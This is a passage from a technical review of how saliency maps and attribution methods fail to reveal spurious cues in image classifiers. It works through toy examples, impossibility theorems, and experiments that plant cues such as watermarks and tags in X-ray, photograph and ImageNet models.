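| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |

DeiT-S could classify a typical photograph from any one of about nine sets of patches, each covering roughly a sixth of the image. A single heatmap can't show which patches belong together or which sets can replace each other. Because there were so many sets, DeiT-S often lost confidence gradually as patches disappeared, so the effect of removing one patch can understate its role.

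The nine sets can share patches, so they are not nine independent reasons. Blurring also preserves the background's colours and rough layout, so some sets may be sufficient only together with a blurred lake.

Redundancy is harder to interpret when one of the two cues is the object. Suppose that either the bird or the lake is enough for the full 4 logits. Removing the lake from this picture changes nothing, so the model's reliance on it, $\Delta_q(x)$, is zero. In another picture, where reeds hide the bird, the prediction would depend on the lake. Integrated gradients would give the lake a score of 2 in the first picture because it splits the 4 logits between the two cues. Both scores are correct, since removal only measures the effect of a single change.

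The ranking can also change when someone retrains the model. If two watermarks always appear together in the training data, one training run may produce a model that uses the left watermark, and another may produce an equally accurate model that uses the right one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that under such conditions no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. A ranking that leaves the two watermarks tied avoids the conflict, but it doesn't show which one a given model uses.

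### Evidence that is not in the picture

A model can also use the fact that something is missing. Let $b$ be the evidence from the bird, $w$ the amount of water, and

$$z_{\text{landbird}} = 0.5b + 2 - 4w.$$

In a picture of a bird on land, $b = 1$ and $w = 0$, so the logit is 2.5. Input × gradient assigns 0.5 to the bird and 0 to everything else. With water behind the same bird, the logit would be −1.5. The absence of water therefore raises the logit by 4, but the map shows only the bird.

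A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an encoded absence in *What is Missing?*. They trained a small network to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. Both kinds had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. For an image without green, integrated gradients marked the red and blue pixels, although the absence of green decided the class.

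An auditor can remedy this by computing the map for the same class on images from other classes. In the example above, the "landbird" map of a lake image gives the water a score of −4. This works only if the auditor has images that contain the cue and the method keeps negative scores, which Grad-CAM discards. Using a lake image as the baseline for integrated gradients would have a similar effect, since $(0 - 1) \times (-4) = 4$.

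Hesse and colleagues also tested the effect of correcting a model using only the ordinary map. They trained a convolutional network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion and no malignant one had a colourful patch beside it. One version of the training penalised any score on the patch in the "benign" map, and another also penalised it in the "malignant" map of benign images.

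| Training | Share of the map on the patch | Accuracy without patches | Malignant lesions, no patch | Malignant lesions with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40% | 51% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty on the "benign" map | 8% | 77% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty on both maps | 7% | 81% | 88% | 43% |

After the first correction, adding a patch to malignant lesions still cut accuracy from 88% to 17%. The network still used the patch as evidence against "malignant", though no longer as strong evidence for "benign". An auditor looking only at the "benign" map might have considered the problem solved, because only 8% of that map lay on the patch.

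Even after the second correction, the network's accuracy on malignant lesions fell from 88% to 43% when a patch was present, so it still relied on the patch. Hesse and colleagues consider the network largely debiased, partly because its score of 81% matches that of a network trained without the bias, but that score comes from images without patches. They report the same conclusions for a vision transformer.

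They also tested ordinary ImageNet models for encoded absences by pasting image fragments into a corner of the pictures that most activated each neuron. In ViT-B/16, a random fragment lowered the average activation from −0.14 to −0.18, and a fragment chosen because it suppressed the neuron lowered it to −0.24. Vision transformers therefore seem to encode absences too, though this test doesn't measure how much these absences affect the predicted class.

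### Maps read from late layers

Methods that score late tokens credit each patch with whatever attention has copied into its token, including information from other patches. In the toy model with a bird, a lake and some sky, such a map correctly shows that the bird's token matters, but it attributes the token's whole score of 1.8 to the bird's pixels, even though two thirds of it came from the lake.

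A method can correct this error by tracing the influence back to the pixels, as integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation do. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* applies the same idea to single tokens, labeling each one with the pixels that drive it in that image.

Papers often publish heatmaps without the details readers need to judge them. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) found papers that do not explain how they treated the class token, or whether they averaged the attention heads before or after weighting them by gradients. The order can change a patch's score. Suppose two heads give a patch attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, with gradients of 0 and 2. Multiplying first gives an average of $(0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2$, while averaging the weights and gradients first gives $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$.

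### Features that carry no information about the label

Maps can also make the opposite error and highlight a feature that has nothing to do with the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with two features. The label $Y$ is 1 or −1, the feature $X_2$ is independent of it, and

$$X_1 = Y - X_2.$$

The best model is $f = X_1 + X_2$, which recovers the label $Y$ exactly. The model needs $X_2$ to cancel the disturbance in $X_1$, even though $X_2$ alone does not help predict $Y$. Such a feature is a suppressor variable. In a picture of a bird, $X_1$ might come from the bird and $X_2$ from the sky, which reveals the lighting.

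If $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 3$, then $X_1 = -2$. Input × gradient gives −2 to the bird and 3 to the sky, so the sky has the largest score. An auditor would probably report the sky as a shortcut, but it isn't a spurious cue because it doesn't predict the label.

The effect doesn't require perfect cancellation. In a second example, $X_1$ is the label plus noise, and $X_2$ is only noise that correlates with the noise in $X_1$. The ratio of the best weights is

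$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},$$

where $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01. The uninformative feature gets slightly more weight than the informative one.

Haufe and colleagues list gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and Shapley values among the methods that give suppressors a score. They also list pixel flipping, a form of the deletion test, so a faithfulness test would not expose the error. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that explanation methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders, which, unlike suppressors, correlate with the label.

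Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the auditor changes. Editing only the sky pixels, from 3 to 0, lowers the output from 1 to −2, so the model relies on those pixels. Changing the real lighting also moves the bird's pixels from −2 to 1, which offsets the change in the sky and leaves the output at 1. The map correctly describes the effect of editing the sky pixels, but people misread it as evidence about the effect of changing the lighting.

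The auditor has to check in the data whether a feature predicts the label by itself to tell a suppressor from a spurious cue, because the model's weights don't contain this information. A suppressor can still cause errors, for instance if someone pastes a bird photographed in shade onto a bright sky. Haufe and colleagues name lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target as possible suppressors in images. Their proofs use small examples, which show that the error can happen but not how common it is in vision transformers.

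### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and the model's average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature, each feature gets the same score as it would from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

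Three models, each with a single input, illustrate the problem. The baseline is 0, the actual input is 1, and each model's output changes linearly between the values in the table.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

When a model has only one input, completeness requires that input's score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Models A and B get the same score, but of the two, only B responds to a small change near the actual input. Model C gets a score of zero, but it responds the most strongly of the three.

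The theorem treats an audit as a test between two hypotheses, for example that the output ignores small changes in a feature, or that it responds to them. The auditor sees only the feature's score and applies some rule to it. Specificity is the probability that the rule clears a model that ignores the feature, and sensitivity is the probability that it flags a model that responds. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. For every rule,

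$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

An auditor who flips a coin gets 0.5 and 0.5, and one who flags everything gets 0 and 1. "No better than guessing" means no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination than these. It doesn't mean the scores are wrong half the time on the models people actually train.

The theorem applies only to families of models flexible enough to behave one way near the image and almost any way further from it, which includes neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models. It also doesn't apply to methods that aren't complete, such as plain gradients, Grad-CAM and attention maps. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always correctly indicate how the model responds to a small enough change in the image, but this is of limited use to an auditor who wants to know what happens when a whole watermark disappears.

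The scores could still be informative if training produces only well-behaved networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks on three sets of small images, including CIFAR-10. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether each method could identify the pixels that affected the output most. Gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME all performed close to guessing. This is limited evidence about spurious cues in vision transformers, because the study did not test transformers, and because a cue usually covers many pixels and an auditor wants to know the effect of removing all of it.

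They also show that running the model repeatedly does work. Suppose that the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the auditor wants to detect a 1% change in output when one pixel changes by up to 5%. Testing $n$ random changes never flags a model that ignores the pixel, and detects a model that responds with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1 - 0.6^n,$$

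which is 92% after five tests. The cost grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs give a probability above 90%.

An auditor who already suspects a particular watermark can find $\Delta_q(x)$ without a saliency map, by running the model on the image with and without the watermark and subtracting the outputs. If a map uses the same image with the watermark cleanly removed as its baseline, completeness forces its scores to add up to exactly that number.

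### Many images, several models and concept maps

Some defenders of saliency maps accept these limits for a single map but argue that auditors should compare many, because averaging can reveal a faint cue. If the tint scores 0.02 per patch and random noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging over 400 pictures reduces the noise to 0.005, and the tint stands out.

Averaging saliency maps across pictures can also hide a cue. If a watermark scores 1 in 5% of the pictures and 0 in the rest, its average score is 0.05, or less at any one spot if its position varies. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* therefore groups pictures with similar maps, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they found the aeroplane border. It tested a ResNet and a vision transformer on five datasets, including Waterbirds, and for both models found several distinct patterns within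 the same dataset, with different error rates.

A saliency map alone also doesn't show whether a bright region is suspicious. Achara and colleagues address this by comparing the maps of three models: the audited one, a reference model trained on balanced data, and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute. They rank the image regions by importance for each model, then measure how closely the audited model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's, after subtracting what the reference model explains.

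In one experiment, the audited model was trained to recognise blond hair from 10,000 portraits, only 50 of which were exceptions to the link between blond hair and women. For a ResNet-50, the agreement was 0.96, and it fell as the researchers added exceptions. Gender was about equally easy to read from the internal states of the audited and reference models, so measuring only how well they encoded gender would have missed the difference.

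Achara and colleagues then weakened the regions they had found through the comparison. Worst-group accuracy on the portraits rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. On chest X-rays, where the suspected cue was the patient's sex, this accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and it fell slightly with a second network. One likely reason is that the cue in the X-rays is more diffuse, so there is no small region to weaken.

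The method requires someone to name the attribute, label it and collect enough balanced data for the reference model. It also assumes that the images line up, as cropped faces do. A region can score highly when both models rank it unusually low, as well as when both rank it high. Because the comparison considers only where a cue is, not what it is, models A and B from the first example would agree perfectly, though one uses shape and the other colour.

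Maps conditioned on a concept address that problem. Achtibat and colleagues start from layer-wise relevance propagation but send the relevance back through one chosen channel of the network at a time. They also show the images in which that channel mattered most, so that a person can name it. For the Northern Flicker, this produced separate maps for "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots", and the dotted plumage contributed most. Adding up scores by concept would also expose the tint, which would total 4 against the bird's 3, provided that some channel represents the tint and someone recognises it.

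Those results come from convolutional networks, and the approach is harder to apply to vision transformers. *ConEx* (2026) computes how much each concept contributes to a vision transformer's predictions, but doesn't locate those contributions in the image. If a yellow beak and a black eye lie in adjacent patches, current methods can't produce a separate map for each. Researchers can overlay a concept's activation on the patches instead, but Han and colleagues found that the patch where a feature is most active is often not the patch that caused the activation.

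## Tests of saliency maps on models with planted cues

Nobody knows for certain which cues an ordinary model relies on, so it is hard to say how often saliency maps mislead auditors. Researchers get around this by planting a cue. They add a known artefact to the training images of one class, train a model, confirm that it relies on the artefact, and then check whether an explanation reveals this.

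### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, designed the version of this test that later studies build on. They trained models to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, or distinguish ten breeds of dog. For each task they planted one of three cues: a small tag with a hospital's initials, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on every training image in the "pre-puberty" class and on no other images. They tested a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, but no transformers.

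To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they computed a spurious score. With $f(x)$ for the predicted class, $j$ for the class that had the cue in training, and $x^{+q}$ for the image with the cue added, the score is

$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big(f(x^{+q}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

If adding the tag changes a model's answer to "pre-puberty" for 180 of the 200 X-rays it had assigned to other age groups, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. The test therefore compares models that nearly always follow the cue with models that almost never do. Many real shortcuts are weaker. For example, swapping the background changed ViT-B/16's answer for only about 6% of the bird pictures that Ghosal and colleagues tested.

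The researchers then computed maps with four gradient-based methods and compared them using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look. Identical images score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used three measures:

- Known-cue detection compares the spurious model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
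- Cause for concern compares the spurious and normal models' maps of the same untagged image. A high value is bad, because an auditor who has only untagged images would see nothing unusual.
- False alarm compares the two models' maps of the same tagged image. A high value is bad, because the map looks the same whether or not the model relies on the tag.

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map of a tagged image with the ideal map. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays:

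| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious and normal models on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal model on tagged images, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

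The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it (top row), but they also highlighted it, somewhat less clearly, when the model ignored it (bottom row). On the dog photographs, this difference almost vanished. With plain gradients, the normal model's maps were even slightly closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the spurious model's (0.71). An auditor who sees the tag highlighted therefore learns little about whether the model relies on it.

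Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of untagged images don't reveal a model's reliance on the tag. Only Guided Backpropagation's similarity score of 0.75 supports this directly, since the other three methods produced rather different maps for the two models. These differences are hard to interpret without the same comparison for two normal models, whose maps might differ as much because training started from different random weights. An auditor also usually has no second model for comparison.

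The blur was much harder to detect. Known-cue detection was 0.13 to 0.21 for hand X-rays and at most 0.35 on any task. However, an appendix table that appears to report the same comparison for hand X-rays gives values from 0.49 to 0.92, so the blur results are less certain than those for the tag.

A model can also make a mistake because the cue is missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier for sheep and cows whose training images included a planted red patch. It mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A Grad-CAM map of that picture can't show the missing patch. The researchers identified the patch by tracing the prediction to the training image that influenced it most, a sheep, and mapping which pixels of that image mattered.

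### Highlighting a cue that the model ignores

A map may highlight a tag simply because the tag stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. They trained convolutional networks on three versions of the data. In the "confounded" version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the "balanced" version, half of each had one, so the watermark did not predict the class. The third version had no watermarks.

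The networks trained on confounded data learned a shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured performance as the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. This probability fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common in both classes.

They then applied five saliency methods to test pictures with and without the watermark. For each map, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one. It was highest for the networks trained only on pictures without watermarks.

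A watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. The difference in training between the confounded and balanced networks explained only 2% to 3%. The five methods included LRP with the settings Lapuschkin and colleagues used when they found the source tag on horse pictures. Without their edits to the pictures, the heatmap would therefore have been weak evidence that the classifier relied on the tag.

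Clark and colleagues also reversed the brightness scale, so that higher numbers meant darker pixels. The networks performed about as well as before. But with one form of LRP and with GradientSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, adding the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to the area it covered. This is probably because these methods in effect multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline, so the score depends partly on how the software stores brightness.

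In a second experiment, the cue was the lightness of the whole picture. The researchers darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. For four of the five methods, the importance given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, regardless of what the network had learned. The exception was deconvolution, an older gradient method, whose maps changed noticeably with lightness only for the networks trained on confounded data.

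These results show that a saliency map can highlight a region the model ignores, but they cover only some methods. Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score, which mixes evidence for and against a class, and did not test Grad-CAM or methods that remove patches. Removing a watermark that the model ignores should leave the output unchanged, apart from any distortion the removal causes.

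### What people conclude from explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers by how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Depending on the condition, participants saw only the predictions or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or concept scores. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues.

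A concept score measures how strongly a class depends on a property the auditor names. The auditor collects images that show the property, such as X-rays with the tag, and trains a linear classifier on the model's internal state to separate them from other images. The classifier gives a direction for the tag, and the concept score measures how the class score changes along that direction. In the automated tests, concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and were less prone to false alarms than the maps. But they revealed a cue only if someone thought to test for it. Scores for the wrist and finger joints did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models.

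These are the participants' median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the participants who knew about possible cues and saw concept scores rejected the spurious model, giving it a median rating of 2. Participants who saw saliency maps rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, so the maps may have helped a little. This is weak evidence, because participants who knew about possible cues but saw no explanation rated the spurious model one point above the normal one.

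*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a user study whose tasks included detecting bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves. As a control, some participants saw a map of whatever stands out in the picture, computed without using the classifier. These participants were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people who saw no explanation. This is a concern for the methods Clark and colleagues tested, because most of the maps those methods produced resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

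### A second network reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures can't show whether an explanation contains useful information. In a toy task with hearts and ovals, they measured known-cue detection on heatmaps of pure noise, which scored 0.965, compared with 1.000 for an ideal explanation. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the similarity of two noise images at almost zero, so the result probably depends on how the software scales the maps. Whatever the cause, readers need a baseline to interpret a value such as 0.65 on this measure.

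Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a second network. They planted a small square, a stripe or whole-image noise in images from dSprites and 3dshapes, two datasets of simple computer-drawn shapes. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They computed explanations from 70 models of each kind and trained the second network to tell from a single explanation which kind of model it came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is this network's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, so guessing gives 0.5.

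The score has a basis in information theory. An ideal reader's loss, in bits, would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. The trained readers were seldom close enough to ideal for their loss to estimate this divergence, so the researchers report accuracy instead. For heatmaps made with integrated gradients, they found:

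| Planted artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated clean images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

"Unrelated clean images" have no artefact and belong to classes that never had it in training. The reader could still identify the spurious models from the heatmaps for these images, almost perfectly on 3dshapes. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps contain substantial information about a model's reliance on a cue, often in a form that people can't see.

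This result is real but of limited use to an auditor. The second network learned from labelled heatmaps of 140 models, half of which relied on the artefact it had to detect. An auditor who doesn't know the cue can't build such a training set. Training this network on models with one artefact and testing it on models with another would be closer to the auditor's situation.

The accuracy on unrelated clean images also suggests that the reader used something other than the cue's location. Cardozo and colleagues constructed ideal heatmaps that marked what each model should use. For unrelated clean images, the ideal heatmaps gave a score of about 0.5, because both kinds of model should use only the shape. Real heatmaps scored higher, so learning the shortcut must have changed the networks in other ways that affect their maps. Such a trace could help detect a spurious model, but it wouldn't identify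 the cue.

The two studies mostly agree once we account for their different questions. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people can recognise a model that relies on a spurious cue from its explanations, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanations contain enough information for a trained program to do so. Concept-based explanations were the most useful kind for people in the first study but generally the least informative in the second. However, the studies used different concept-based methods, and Cardozo and colleagues' version reduced each image to a few concept labels, which give a program less information than a full heatmap.

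### Catching cues by their location

Saliency maps do better with cues that occupy a distinct area outside the object. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) planted watermarks in random corners of zebra pictures and trained networks to distinguish zebras from horses. They used a segmentation model to outline named parts of each picture, then averaged the saliency of each part over many pictures. The watermark scored 0.0135, the mane 0.0051 and the hooves 0.0013. Grouping parts by name rather than position let them average the watermark's saliency even though its location varied. The method revealed the watermark even when the shortcut had little effect on accuracy.

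Given what Clark and colleagues found, a high score for a watermark is more convincing when the score is lower for a model that doesn't rely on the watermark. Hinns and Martens made a similar comparison with photographs of actions such as diving and climbing. A network trained on more varied settings gave more importance to the person than the original network did, and generally less to the water or rock.

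These photograph and X-ray experiments all used convolutional networks. Their ranking of saliency methods may not hold for transformers, because rankings varied a lot between models in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, though that benchmark planted no cue. The skin-lesion experiment by Hesse and colleagues planted a cue and included a vision transformer.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* tests three versions of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet photographs with their natural cues. The researchers removed one patch token at a time and recorded the drop $\Delta_i$ in the model's confidence in the correct class. They then compared the $n_{\text{in}}$ patches inside the object's bounding box, $B_{\text{in}}$, with the $n_{\text{out}}$ patches outside it, $B_{\text{out}}$. The average and maximum Token Spuriosity Index are

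$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{i \in B_{\text{out}}} \Delta_i}{\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{i \in B_{\text{in}}} \Delta_i}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{i \in B_{\text{out}}} \Delta_i}{\max_{i \in B_{\text{in}}} \Delta_i}.$$

A value above 1 means the patches outside the box matter more than those inside. Suppose a bird covers the 40 patches inside the box, with an average drop of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.04. Outside the box, a watermark covers two patches with a drop of 0.06 each, and the other 154 patches have no effect. The average index is 0.08 because those 154 patches lower the average outside the box, but the maximum index is 1.5.

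The researchers left out 11,221 photographs whose bounding box covered more than 160 of the 196 patches. All three models classified 26,317 of the remaining photographs correctly, with these mean scores:

| Index and object size | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, all sizes | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Maximum, 1–40 patches | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Maximum, 121–160 patches | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
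| Average, all sizes | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

MAE first learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The three models have the same architecture, so DINO's lower scores suggest that its training makes it rely less on what lies outside the box. The maximum index also picked out photographs in which the most influential patches lay on a watermark instead of the object. An auditor could use the index to find this kind of cue without suspecting it in advance.

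Part of the maximum index's rise for small objects may be a statistical effect, although the researchers consider the index more sensitive for such objects. A small object leaves many patches outside the box, and the largest of many random values tends to exceed the largest of a few. If all 196 drops were random noise from the same normal distribution, the index would be around 1.4 for an object of 20 patches and 0.9 for one of 140, even if the model relied on both regions equally.

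The bounding box is a poor standard in other ways too. For rapeseed, the box covers a few plants in one photograph and the whole field in another. A ping-pong ball may fill only one patch, so the model has to use the ball's surroundings. ImageNet has separate classes for "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard" with nearly identical pictures, and "space bar" had the highest maximum index for the supervised model, at 4.99. Under this score, everything outside the box counts as suspect, including the rest of the keyboard.

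Where exact outlines were available, using them instead of boxes usually changed the scores by less than 0.05, so loose boxes are not the main problem. Even an exact outline cannot reveal a spurious cue inside the object, such as its texture, because the index counts everything inside the outline as a core feature.

### Eleven attribution methods on chest X-rays

With natural images, researchers have to establish what a model relied on before they can judge its map. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) gives the example of datasets for detecting AI-generated images, which commonly store real images as JPEG files and generated ones as PNG files. If a detector relies on this difference, its map can be faithful and still mislead anyone who reads it as evidence about the image's content.

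Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used image editing to establish which part of an X-ray a model's answer depended on. They asked six models that take images and text whether a finding, such as an enlarged heart, was present. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the region that experts had marked, and kept its answer when the editor altered the rest of the image. This left 3,940 cases from three datasets, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with step-by-step reasoning.

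The researchers then tested whether 11 attribution methods could find the marked region. They drew boxes around the highest-scoring parts of each map and divided the area shared with the experts' boxes by the total area that either covered. A perfect match scores 100%. The table gives results for direct answers, averaged over the six models, for some of the methods and for MedFocus, the researchers' own:

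| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that none of the 11 methods reliably finds the evidence. Even the best scores can be misleading. Gradient-weighted attention covered nearly all of the marked region on every dataset, but on ImaGenome about 61% of the area it highlighted was outside that region. It seems to have scored well there by highlighting most of the image, which is little help to a doctor.

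Some of the low scores come from the rule for turning maps into boxes, which kept only the top tenth of the non-zero values in each map. When the researchers chose the cut-off separately for each method and model, the average score for integrated gradients rose from 13.2% to 26.4%, about level with occlusion at 25.8%. Both remained well below MedFocus, at 37.9%.

MedFocus blacks out anatomical regions, such as the left lung, one at a time or in preset groups, and picks the region or group whose removal most lowers the probability of the original answer. It only has to choose from a short list of plausible regions. That list comes from ImaGenome, which may help explain MedFocus's large lead on that dataset. On VinDR-CXR, it barely beat occlusion.

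This benchmark has no planted spurious cue. The target region contains the finding itself, so the benchmark tests whether maps locate a core feature that the model needs. The model may also use evidence elsewhere in the image, and a map that correctly highlights that evidence would score lower.

Most correct answers failed the editing checks, though this doesn't necessarily mean the models used shortcuts. Gemma3-4B, one of the six models, answered about 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3% of all questions passed every check. Each question asks about a finding that experts had marked as present, so the correct answer is always "yes". A model that tends to say "yes" would get most questions right and keep its answer after the edit, without relying on any cue in the image.

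## What neurons and attention heads show and leave out

A pixel map can give a bird's patch the same score whether the model uses the bird's shape or its colour. Scores for parts of the model might distinguish the two cases if one part responds to shape and another to colour. In ViT-B/16, these parts include 144 attention heads and, in each layer's MLP, 3,072 hidden units called neurons.

### Scoring a neuron or a head

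The most common score comes from ablation. The researcher sets a part's output to zero, or to its average over many images, then runs the rest of the model as usual and records how far the logit falls. The average is often safer, because a part may never output zero in normal use, and zeroing it can then disturb later layers for reasons unrelated to the image.

Another score needs no second run. The final class token is a sum of everything the layers added to it, so the logit splits into one term per part. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use this for CLIP. Apart from normalisation, the direct contribution of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to class $c$ is

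$$d_{\ell,h} = \Big\langle t_c,\; P\sum_i \alpha_i W_{VO}\, z_i \Big\rangle.$$

Here $t_c$ is CLIP's vector for the class name, $z_i$ is token $i$ as it enters the layer, and $\alpha_i$ is the class token's attention weight on token $i$. The matrix $W_{VO}$ turns a token into what the head adds to the class token, and $P$ maps the result into CLIP's shared space for images and text.

This score leaves out indirect effects. Suppose a head in layer 4 copies information about water into the bird's patch tokens, and a head in layer 10 passes it on to the class token. The score counts only the layer 10 head's contribution. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all MLPs with their averages, the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. This small drop doesn't show that the MLPs are unimportant, because the late attention heads still received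 the MLPs' outputs.

### One neuron, several properties

Both scores describe a part of the network, but an auditor wants to know about a property such as "water". Let $b$, $w$ and $t$ be 1 if a picture shows a bird, water or a hospital-style tag, and 0 otherwise. Two neurons respond to these three properties:

$$n_1 = b + w, \qquad n_2 = t + w.$$

Model A computes its "waterbird" logit as $n_1 - n_2$, and model B as $n_1 + n_2$.

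| Picture shows | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Logit, model A | Logit, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Water | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tag | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bird and water | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Bird and tag | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both neurons are polysemantic: each responds to several unrelated properties. The response to water is spread over both. Removing the water from a picture of a bird on water lowers model B's logit from 3 to 1, so model B relies on water. Model A's logit stays at 1 because its two responses to water cancel out.

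Ablating $n_1$ doesn't reveal this difference, because it lowers the logit by 2 in both models on the picture of a bird on water. An auditor who had labelled $n_1$ a "water neuron" would conclude that both models rely on water. The auditor can't always identify the properties from the activations either, since a bird with a tag produces the same pair of values as water alone. This overlap causes few errors if birds and tags rarely appear together.

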